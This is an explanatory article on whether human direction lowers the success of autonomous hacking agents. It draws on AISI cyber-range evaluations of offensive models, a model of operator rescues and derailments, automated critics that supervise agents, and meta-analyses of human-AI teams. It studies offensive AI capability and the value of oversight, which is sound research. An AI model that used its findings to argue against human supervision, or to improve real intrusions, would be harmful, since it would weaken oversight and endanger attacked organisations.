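# When human direction lowers the success of autonomous hacking agents

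## What it means for a human operator to lower an agent's performance

A hacking agent is a language model that attacks computer systems by running ordinary security tools. It plans a step, reads the tool's output and uses it to choose the next step, without a person choosing each move. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the software that connects models to such tools "agentic offensive frameworks". According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, organisations in several sectors were attacked with these frameworks in autumn 2026, and the NCSC considers the combination of human attackers, models and frameworks an emerging threat.

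A human operator (the person who sets an agent's task, watches it, approves its steps or redirects it) can make the agent less likely to succeed than if it had been left to work alone. This can happen even though the agent is fast and cheap to run and the operator may know a good deal about how real networks work. Researchers who study people and machines together call this negative complementarity.

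The effect matters most for uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance on harmful tasks or dual-use ones, which also have legitimate uses. In the simplest design, researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group a model, and compare how often each succeeds. The difference estimates how much the model would help an attacker. But an attacker could also give an agent a target and leave it to work alone. If the agent does better that way, a trial of people using AI understates how much the attacker has gained.

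### Tests that yield a success rate

Comparing people with agents requires an unambiguous outcome, and hacking exercises provide one. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, inside a vulnerable system. Recovering the flag proves that the break-in worked.

CTF challenges are mostly short and self-contained. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their faults as a test of advanced models: they lack realism, have limited complexity, and represent defensive monitoring poorly. For those reasons, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, moved from adapting public CTF challenges to building its own cyber ranges. AISI defines a range as a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The chain starts once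 the attacker has a foothold in the network. The Last Ones, the range with the longest published record, has about 20 machines on four subnets and a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

A range gives two scores, the success rate, which here means the share of attempts that reach the goal, and the average number of steps completed. An operator could raise one and lower the other, for example by getting the agent past an early obstacle in every run and then leading it away from the last one.

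### Three conditions and the differences between them

The same set of tasks can be attempted in three ways: by people without AI (human-alone), by the agent without help (agent-alone), and by people working with the agent (directed). The success rates in these conditions are *H*, *A* and *D*, respectively.

Augmentation means that the directed condition outperforms one named member of the pair, usually the human, so *D* > *H*. Synergy is stricter and requires *D* to exceed both *H* and *A*. Negative complementarity means that *D* falls below the larger of *H* and *A*. Because the question here is how a person affects an agent, negative complementarity will mean *D* < *A* unless stated otherwise.

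*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the same two yardsticks. Pooled over 106 experiments, the combinations beat humans alone (augmentation) but not the better of the human and the AI (synergy). According to the paper, augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as it might in a hospital that needs a doctor's signature. Where full automation is allowed, synergy is the right measure, because people could simply use whichever of the two performs better alone. Synergy is therefore the measure that applies to attackers, since no regulation obliges a criminal to keep a human in the loop.

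Suppose that people alone succeed in 30% of attempts, the agent alone in 60%, and people directing the agent in 50%. Researchers who tested only the human-alone and directed conditions would correctly report an uplift of 20 percentage points. But they could not tell that human direction had lowered the agent's success rate by 10 points, or that an attacker who switched from working unaided to letting the agent work alone would gain 30 points.

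Now suppose people alone succeed in 70% of attempts, the agent alone in 40%, and the two together in 55%. The directed condition again falls short of its better member, this time by 15 points, so this is also negative complementarity in the broad sense. But the better member is now the human. The person raised the agent's success rate by 15 points, so it would be a mistake to cite this result as evidence that operators lower the agent's performance. The problem is that skilled people did worse with the AI than without it. An uplift study includes a human-alone condition, so it would measure this as an uplift of minus 15 points.

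The third row below shows the averages a researcher would see after combining equal numbers of tasks from each case into one test.

| Tasks | Human alone | Agent alone | Directed | Directed minus human | Directed minus agent | Directed minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second case | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
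| Both, in equal numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

On the mixed test, the directed condition scores higher than either member, which is synergy by definition, although it scored lower than the better member on every kind of task in the mix. This can happen because the larger of two averages never exceeds the average of the larger values, and is smaller whenever each member is better at some of the tasks. Here the larger average is 0.50, while giving each task to whichever member is better at it would score 0.65.

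The fair baseline depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can't tell which tasks suit the agent, and must work the same way on all of them, does best by directing it (0.525 against 0.50), while one who can tell does best by never directing it.

There is good reason to think that people are better at some hacking tasks and AI at others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment outside hacking that shows how such differences affect the combined score. The experimenters changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people shown the AI's prediction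 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

People lowered the AI's score by 4 points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. A reader who saw only the average, a gain of 6.5 points, would conclude that having a person check the AI is always worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor judges of when to overrule it. This hypothesis concerns people judging single predictions, whereas an agent's run is a long sequence of dependent steps in which one bad instruction can spoil everything after it.

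### How much the person controls

A person can direct an agent in quite different ways, and a result from one may not hold for another. These ways can be ordered by how much of the attack comes from the person.

The loosest is choosing the target. The operator states the goal, provides network access and does nothing more. Somebody has to do this in every test, including the ones that count as agent-alone. In AISI's newest range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received their objective "and nothing else". Setting the task is therefore common to the agent-alone and directed conditions, and any difference between them has to come from what the person does afterwards. (Outside the laboratory a badly chosen target is of course a way for an operator to lower an agent's success, but a trial that hands everyone the same tasks cannot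 pick it up.)

Under step approval, the agent proposes each action, or each risky one, and waits for the operator's decision. The operator can refuse but doesn't supply an alternative, so the plan remains the agent's. An operator who steers occasionally leaves the agent running and steps in when he thinks he should, to offer a hint, tell it to drop a line of attack, or stop the run. He intervenes in far fewer steps than an approver reviews, but steering ranks higher on this scale because he can replace the agent's plan with his own.

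Relaying commands by hand is the tightest of the four arrangements. The model sits in a chat window with no tools. The person reads its suggestion, types a command into a terminal, and pastes back as much of the output as seems relevant. The model learns about the target only through the person, and strictly speaking it is no longer an agent. This makes comparisons with an agent working alone difficult, because moving to a chat window adds a person's judgement and also removes the model's direct access to tools. If the success rate drops, the cause may be bad decisions or just slow and selective copying. Both would count as a loss under human direction, but a better interface would fix only the copying problem.

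Real attacks fall at various points along this range. In August 2025, two engineers at MITRE, an American research organisation, discussed one of them, the LameHug malware, in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. LameHug carried task descriptions in plain language and sent them to an outside model, which turned them into commands. One of the engineers, Gianpaolo Russo, said that human operators had scripted all of the control in advance and that the model handled only low-level work. He expected agents to make the decisions in later campaigns, with people keeping only "very high-level control", because human attention is the bottleneck when one operator has many targets. If he is right, attackers will direct their agents less so they can attack more targets, whether or not they learn how this affects their success rate.

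### How well agents do alone

An operator can lower an agent's success rate only if that rate is above zero, and on long attacks it was zero until recently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

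AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so ten attempts are too few to detect a loss of 10 points like the one in the first invented case.

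An agent's success rate without human direction also depends on the resources testers allow. AISI gave each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and found that performance was still rising at that limit. If an unaided agent with that allowance were compared with operators who had an afternoon and a small allowance, the result would reflect the difference in resources as much as the effect of the operators.

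The figures from the spring are out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

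Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company's network. The developers' safeguards were off, and although the range had automated endpoint protection, no security team was watching or responding. The models started without login credentials, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start.

AISI nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the institute lists better software around the model, a bigger budget and a human steering the agent among the things that could improve the results. AISI did not test human steering, so its benefit is an assumption, though a common one. An operator could not raise the success rate on this range, because the agent already succeeded in 12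 runs out of 12. The operator might still save time or resources, but any effect on the measured success rate would have to be a decrease.

That would change on a network with defenders. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm, and an experienced operator might well know better than the agent when to avoid them. It also changes with the choice of tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A human operator could have improved the result only on the 140 challenges the model failed, and worsened it only on the 86 it solved.

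## How stepping in can cost more successes than it saves

An operator supervising a better agent can match its success rate by never stepping in, so directing the agent should never be worse than leaving it to run. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument from decision theory. It models a person who has her own information and receives an AI's recommendation before deciding. If she knows how reliable each source is and how much their information overlaps, she can disregard whatever adds nothing, so the recommendation can't make her decisions worse on average.

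If human direction does lower the success rate, the operator may have stepped in wrongly, or he may have decided everything correctly but used up time the agent needed. The interface may also have left him no choice but to take part, as when a person has to copy every command from a chat window to a terminal.

### Rescues against derailments

A simple model shows when wrong interventions outweigh right ones. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the agent alone succeeds with probability *p*. The operator intervenes in a fraction *s* of the runs that would have succeeded and a fraction *f* of the runs that would have failed. When he intervenes in a run that was going to succeed, he derails it with probability *d*. When he intervenes in a run that was going to fail, he rescues it with probability *r*. The success rate under direction is then

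*D* = *p*(1 − *s*·*d*) + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*r*

The first term counts the successes that survive the operator, and the second counts the failures that he turns into successes. Direction lowers the success rate when the derailments outnumber the rescues, which happens when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *f*·*r*/(*s*·*d*)

An operator with fairly good judgement might step into 80% of the failing runs and only 20% of the successful ones (*f* = 0.8, *s* = 0.2), and be slightly more likely to rescue a failing run than to derail a good one (*r* = 0.3, *d* = 0.25).

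| Agent alone | Successes derailed | Failures rescued | Directed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.382 | +0.182 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.595 | +0.095 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.808 | +0.008 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.879 | −0.021 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.950 | −0.050 |

The break-even point is about *p* = 0.83. The operator is equally skilled in every row, but with a better agent he has fewer failing runs to rescue and more successful ones to spoil. Better judgement about when to step in would raise the break-even point, but the gains above it would still be small. At *p* = 0.9, an operator who stepped into every failing run and no successful ones would add only 3 points.

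Longer attacks make this worse, because every step gives the operator another chance to interfere. Suppose that in a run that is going well, he has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stepping in at each step. Over 22 steps, he interferes at least once in about 20% of such runs, which is the value of *s* in the table. Over 200 steps, the share rises to 87%. Even if he also steps into every failing run, the break-even point then falls to about 0.58.

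Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derived the same condition for automated supervisors and tested it. Their supervisor, called the critic, was a small language model that watched another model, the agent, and estimated its chance of failing. When the estimate passed 60%, the critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and warned the agent that it was probably failing. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Given one failing run and one successful run, it would rate the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time.

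The critic still lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, from 64% to 38.5%, even with the best of four versions of the critic. With the best version for each model, Qwen-3-8B's rate fell by 2.3 points and GLM-4.7's did not change. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores at which all three models usually fail. There it raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

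In a pilot on 50 of the household tasks, the critic turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. These rates already include how often the critic stepped in, so they correspond to *f*·*r* and *s*·*d* in the model above. At those rates, a critic can help only agents that succeed less than about 18% of the time. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 10.7% of the time in the pilot.

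The 56% may overstate the harm. Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs of the same task, and an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time even if nobody steps in. Such reversals happen in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate both the rescue and the derailment figures. The changes in overall success rate are therefore better evidence than the break-even point.

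More importantly, the same critic lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 points and didn't lower another's. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to how well each agent copes with correction mid-task, and they calculate that even perfect prediction of failure would have gained only 4 to 8 points. A human operator might do better because he can tell the agent what to do instead, while this critic could only warn it or make it retry. But specific advice can also do more harm when it is wrong, because the agent may spend hours following it. The experiment supports the form of the model but provides little evidence about the values of *r* and *d* for people. Those have to come from records of real operators.

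The timing of an intervention also matters. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two automated methods that use an agent's uncertainty to decide when to intervene. One intervenes during the run. The other waits until the agent finishes and, if the agent reports low confidence in its answer, restarts the task with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, waiting gave higher accuracy for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

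In a CTF challenge, an operator can do better still, because the flag proves whether the run worked. If he waits for the agent to stop and restarts only the runs that produced no flag, he never interrupts a winning run, so *s* is zero. This takes longer, because hopeless runs continue to the end.

### Time and the interface

An operator who makes no mistakes can still lower the success rate if the agent has to wait for him. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds at a constant rate of 0.2 per hour. Its chance of success within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−0.2*t*), or 0.865 for ten hours. Now suppose the agent must ask for approval after every five minutes of work, and the operator takes five minutes to answer. The agent then works for only five of the ten hours, and its chance of success falls to 0.632.

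The person directing the agent has lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points by saying yes 60 times. To make up for this with good advice, he would have to turn 63% of the runs still unfinished after five hours of work into successes.

The constant rate is a simplification, because an attack with many dependent steps has almost no chance of finishing in its first hour, and most of its chance comes late. If an attack always takes eight hours and the limit is ten, it still succeeds after two hours of waiting but fails after three. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. With a limit of 20 hours, five hours of approvals would have stopped at least half of such runs before they finished. Without a limit, the approvals would only have made them finish later. Whether delay matters therefore depends on what sets the deadline, which could be the rules of a trial,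 the operator's working day, or defenders who will eventually notice.

*LHAW* (2026), a paper on tasks that take an agent dozens to hundreds of steps, lists three drawbacks of involving a person: this waiting, the interruption to the person's own work, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too many questions.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that some checking saves time. In their study, *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition they checked the work only at the end, and in the other the agent also paused for confirmation at points chosen using a model of the expected time required. The extra checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, because people caught errors before the agent had built further work on them.

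The delay example is consistent with this. Participants in both conditions had to repair the work until it was correct, so the study measured how soon people reached a correct result and had no condition in which the agent ran alone. Zhou and colleagues were also considering agents that fail often, citing accuracies of about 30% on tasks with many steps. At that accuracy, stepping in is also the better choice under the intervention model. Zhou and colleagues' method places checks where they are expected to save more time than they take, rather than requiring approval for everything.

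A restricted interface does harm differently, by lowering *p* before the operator makes any decision. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs with direct access to its tools but in only 70% when a person has to copy its commands and their output. The operator from the table would improve that to 73.7% through his judgement, which is still about 16 points below the agent working alone.

### When the pair can beat its better member

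The model above assumes rescue and derailment rates without explaining them. Several formal results bear on what determines these rates, because they describe when a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. Nearly all of these results concern single predictions, such as a diagnosis, so their assumptions need checking before the results can be applied to a long attack.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who sees an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the task herself. Solving it takes effort *λ*, a mistake carries a penalty *β*, and she is right with the same probability *a* on every task. Her best policy is to accept the answer whenever the AI's confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). If she is always right, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, she should accept any answer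 the AI is at least 75% confident in. Under this policy she can never lower the AI's accuracy, because she overrides it only when it is less likely to be right than she is.

This is the "do nothing" argument again, and it assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate, that operators know their own ability, and that they can start the task afresh. An operator who takes over mid-attack inherits whatever the agent has already done, including changes the operator may not know about. The chance of success then depends on when the operator takes over, and may be well below what it would have been from the start.

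Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study what happens when people don't choose so well. They divide tasks into kinds and assume that on each kind, the pair's error lies between the person's error and the algorithm's. Under this assumption, the pair can't beat its better member if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of task, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every kind.

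Their examples show how hard the condition is to meet. A doctor grading the severity of a disease is off by 1 grade on half of the patients and by 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75. An algorithm is off by 0.35 and 0.65 on the same two groups, an average of 0.5. If the doctor gives 75% of the weight to whichever is better for each patient, the average error is 0.53, still worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor gives 90% of the weight to whichever is worse, the error is 0.79, worse than either alone. The 75% weighting would help if the doctor and algorithm had more different strengths. With errors of 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctor and 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm, it gives an average error of 0.45, better than either alone.

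The assumption that the pair's success rate falls between the person's and the agent's doesn't hold for long tasks. The pair can do worse than both, for example if the operator changes something the agent was relying on. It can also do better than both, even when the agent alone is better than the person at every complete task. Suppose an attack has two stages. A person completes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, so he finishes 18% of attacks. The agent's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, so it finishes 42%. If the person did the first stage and the agent the second, they would finish 63%. This is probably the best theoretical argument for human direction, although it requires an operator who knows which stage he should do and can hand over without disrupting the attack.

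*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows why it is hard to know when to take over. It considers yes-or-no questions for which the human and the AI each give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when either gives "yes" a 70% chance, the answer is "yes" 70% of the time. The paper proves that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule always follows the same one, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

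An operator whose confidence is perfectly calibrated can still be wrong most of the times he overrules the agent. Suppose he makes 100 judgements with 95% confidence, and 95 of them are right. The agent disagrees with all five of his wrong judgements and three of his right ones. If he overrules it in all eight cases, he will be wrong in five of them.

The theorem doesn't transfer to hacking, because an agent's run is a long series of open-ended choices, nobody attaches calibrated probabilities to them, and the proof shows only that bad situations exist, not how common they are. But the problem with disagreement does transfer, since an operator usually steps in because he thinks the agent is wrong. The exception also transfers, so an operator can safely redirect an agent that is attacking a machine he knows is switched off. Redirecting it on a hunch that another approach is more promising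 is much riskier. Peng and colleagues note that people can also do better by learning from experience when each party tends to be right, so an operator who has seen the outcomes of many runs might reasonably trust his hunches more.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a limit on how strongly a human's and an AI's errors can correlate before combining their answers stops helping. The exact limit deserves little trust, because its simple form holds only for accuracies near chance and the preprint describes it inconsistently. The preprint sets the limit roughly equal to the parties' accuracy, which would allow near-perfect parties to have highly correlated errors, but it also claims that such parties need almost uncorrelated errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that correlation matters, and reports that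 current models don't naturally meet its conditions for complementarity on several forecasting benchmarks. Guo and colleagues exclude interactions that produce new answers, so their limit doesn't cover steering an agent.

Still, shared errors lower the rescue rate, *r*, in the intervention model. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges. At the assumed rescue rate, the operator from the table would raise that to about 115. If people can't solve the other 140 challenges either, *r* is close to zero, and the same operator would lower the total to about 82. As agents improve, operators may be unable to fix a growing share of the remaining failures, in which case a fixed rescue rate overstates how many runs they would rescue.

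### What the operator knows and the agent does not

Human direction may still help when an operator knows something the agent doesn't, such as how the target organisation works, what its defenders watch, or what an earlier break-in revealed. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) treat differences in information and in ability as the two main sources of complementarity. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from tables of data, and participants saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house that the AI had not seen. Together, the person and the AI made more accurate estimates than either did alone.

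Hemmer and colleagues also give an invented example with 25 tasks that fits the intervention model well. The AI alone gets 12 right. Working with a person corrects six of its 13 failures but undoes two of its 12 successes, which raises the total to 16. If those two rates stayed the same, the person would start to lower the total once the AI's own success rate passed about 73%.

How useful the operator's information is depends on how much of it the agent already has, and on whether the operator realises this. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI's advice as independent of their own evidence when both come partly from the same source. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, it rises to 83.1%, provided they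 used different evidence. If they read the same scan in the same way, the chance remains 6.5% because the second flag adds no information.

An operator watching an agent's terminal can count the same evidence twice. If the agent reports that a line of attack looks hopeless, the operator may read the same output, agree, and stop the run, treating their agreement as extra confirmation. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually outperform a person using AI, however little the person's information overlaps with the AI's. The proof concerns a person estimating a single quantity, so it is at most suggestive about attacks that take hours.

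The house-price experiment is a limited argument for stepping in because its participants couldn't give the photograph to the AI. An operator can write much of what he knows into the task description before the agent starts, so the agent can use that information without being interrupted. Intervention has an advantage only when the information arrives during the run, when he didn't see its relevance until he watched the agent, or when he can't easily put it into words. In some of these cases, the agent could also ask him. *LHAW* describes the ideal agent as one that asks only when the answer would help more than the interruption would hurt, and otherwise continues by itself.

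## Meta-analyses of people and AI working together

Researchers have now run enough experiments to pool results on whether people improve an AI's work more often than they make it worse. In most of these experiments, a participant sees an AI's answer to a problem and then keeps or changes it. The tasks include classifying images, predicting house prices and translating computer code, so applying the results to hacking takes some care.

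Vaccaro and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers, and kept 74. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 results because many of them tested several versions of the AI or used several measures of performance.

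Because every experiment had to include the AI working alone, the data can show whether people made its performance worse. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone but that they can do together. Long attacks may have been such tasks until agents began to finish them in 2026.

### The pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the alternative it was compared with. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the difference is 4.6 points. Using *g* allows accuracy to be pooled with completion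 times or ratings of quality, but a pooled *g* cannot be converted into a change in an agent's success rate. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The table gives the pooled effects with their 95% intervals. A negative number means that the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Results | Against the better member | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
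|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| People stronger | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | +0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | +1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

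(When the AI is stronger, it is also the better member, so −0.54 and −0.53 estimate the same thing. They differ slightly because each column comes from a separate statistical model.)

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The comparison with AI alone is less clear. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, teams did not surpass AI systems working on their own, but the pooled estimate is a gain of 0.30, with an interval that just includes zero. That estimate averages two opposite effects. When people were stronger than the AI, adding them raised its score enormously, mainly because it had done so badly without them. When the AI was stronger, adding people lowered its score by about half a standard deviation. The second case applies to an attacker who is less capable than his agent.

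The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, such as a text, the combination did slightly better. The confidence interval for creation tasks includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006).

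The gain in creation tasks is weaker evidence for directing an agent than it looks. Adding people raised the AI's score by 1.07, while adding the AI raised people's scores by only 0.52. People alone must therefore have outperformed the AI alone on average, which by itself would predict a gain. The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the same tasks might show losses with models that write better than the participants.

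Telling participants how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no detectable difference to how the person and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. The pooled effect was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without.

### How much the average can predict

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the comparison with the better member reflects real differences between studies. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them are gains. This is close to the observed share for accuracy on decision tasks, where 140 of 315 results (44%) were positive.

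Knowing that the AI is stronger helps only somewhat in predicting the effect, because the same calculation for those experiments suggests that about a third of the true effects are still gains. The pooled loss is therefore a reason to expect that a weaker operator will lower a strong agent's success rate, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result with a particular operator and interface.

The average is fairly robust. It stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single paper, experiment or result is left out, and excluding 11 outliers gives −0.25. Two tests for publication bias showed no sign of it in the comparison with the better member, but did in the comparison with people alone, where small studies reported larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that publication bias would favour studies in which AI and people work well together, so it can't explain a loss. That seems right,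 although surprising failures can also get published.

Using the higher scorer in the experiment as the baseline creates a smaller problem. When the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher scorer is sometimes the one that got lucky, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. This matters little when one is much better than the other.

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows how much reviewers changed the paper. The manuscript they first saw, in 2023, covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. One reviewer objected to the narrow range of years and tasks. Another wanted an analysis of which study features were associated with success, and suggested cutting the GPT-3 work. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments, expanded the review and added that analysis. The manuscript used "weak synergy"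 to mean that a person and an AI together beat only one of the two working alone. In the second round, a reviewer pointed out that this often gives the AI no benefit, so Vaccaro and colleagues renamed the comparison with people alone "augmentation". A reviewer new to the paper asked for separate results depending on whether the person or the AI was stronger, because the combined figure hid important information.

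A reviewer raised the objection most relevant to hacking, that people supervise AI mainly to catch rare and serious errors, which an average doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted this and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity, but they could not settle the question with their data. An operator might likewise lower an agent's success rate while preventing the one run in a hundred that attacks the wrong organisation, and a count of captured flags would show only the lower success rate.

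### Feedback and learning

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and recorded how each result was obtained. The median participant dealt with 30 cases, usually in a single session. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after they had responded.

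Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without this feedback, using a method that allows for publication bias. Without feedback, the team's effect relative to its better member alone was −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, it was +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). They call the difference of 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69) tentative evidence.

The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and a gain of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether it was good. They found no evidence that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanation.

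This plausibly accounts for why explanations made no difference in the original analysis, since two opposite effects could have cancelled out. But it rests on 10 studies, none of which randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even their most favourable estimate is compatible with no gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone. The reanalysis weakens the claim that people inevitably lower a better AI's score, but it does not show that feedback would prevent this.

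### Later experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other predictive models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using language-model agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The preprint, dated 26 October 2026, covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

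People with generative AI also did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded 8 outlying experiments, this shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

In the earlier data, results seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues described as a possible sign of progress. The newer figure doesn't support that interpretation, although the two analyses cover different kinds of AI and aren't strictly comparable.

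Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone, and these come from 54 experiments. The other 91% can't show whether people working with AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. The earlier analysis excluded studies without an AI-only condition, whereas *AutoAnalysis* includes them to compare people working with AI to people working alone. Most of this research on generative AI therefore has the same gap as a two-group uplift study, and the 54 experiments that avoid it may not be typical of the rest.

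*AutoAnalysis* also adds to the doubts about creation tasks. Generative AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions and about equalled them at creation. The advantage people seem to have had in the older creation experiments has largely disappeared.

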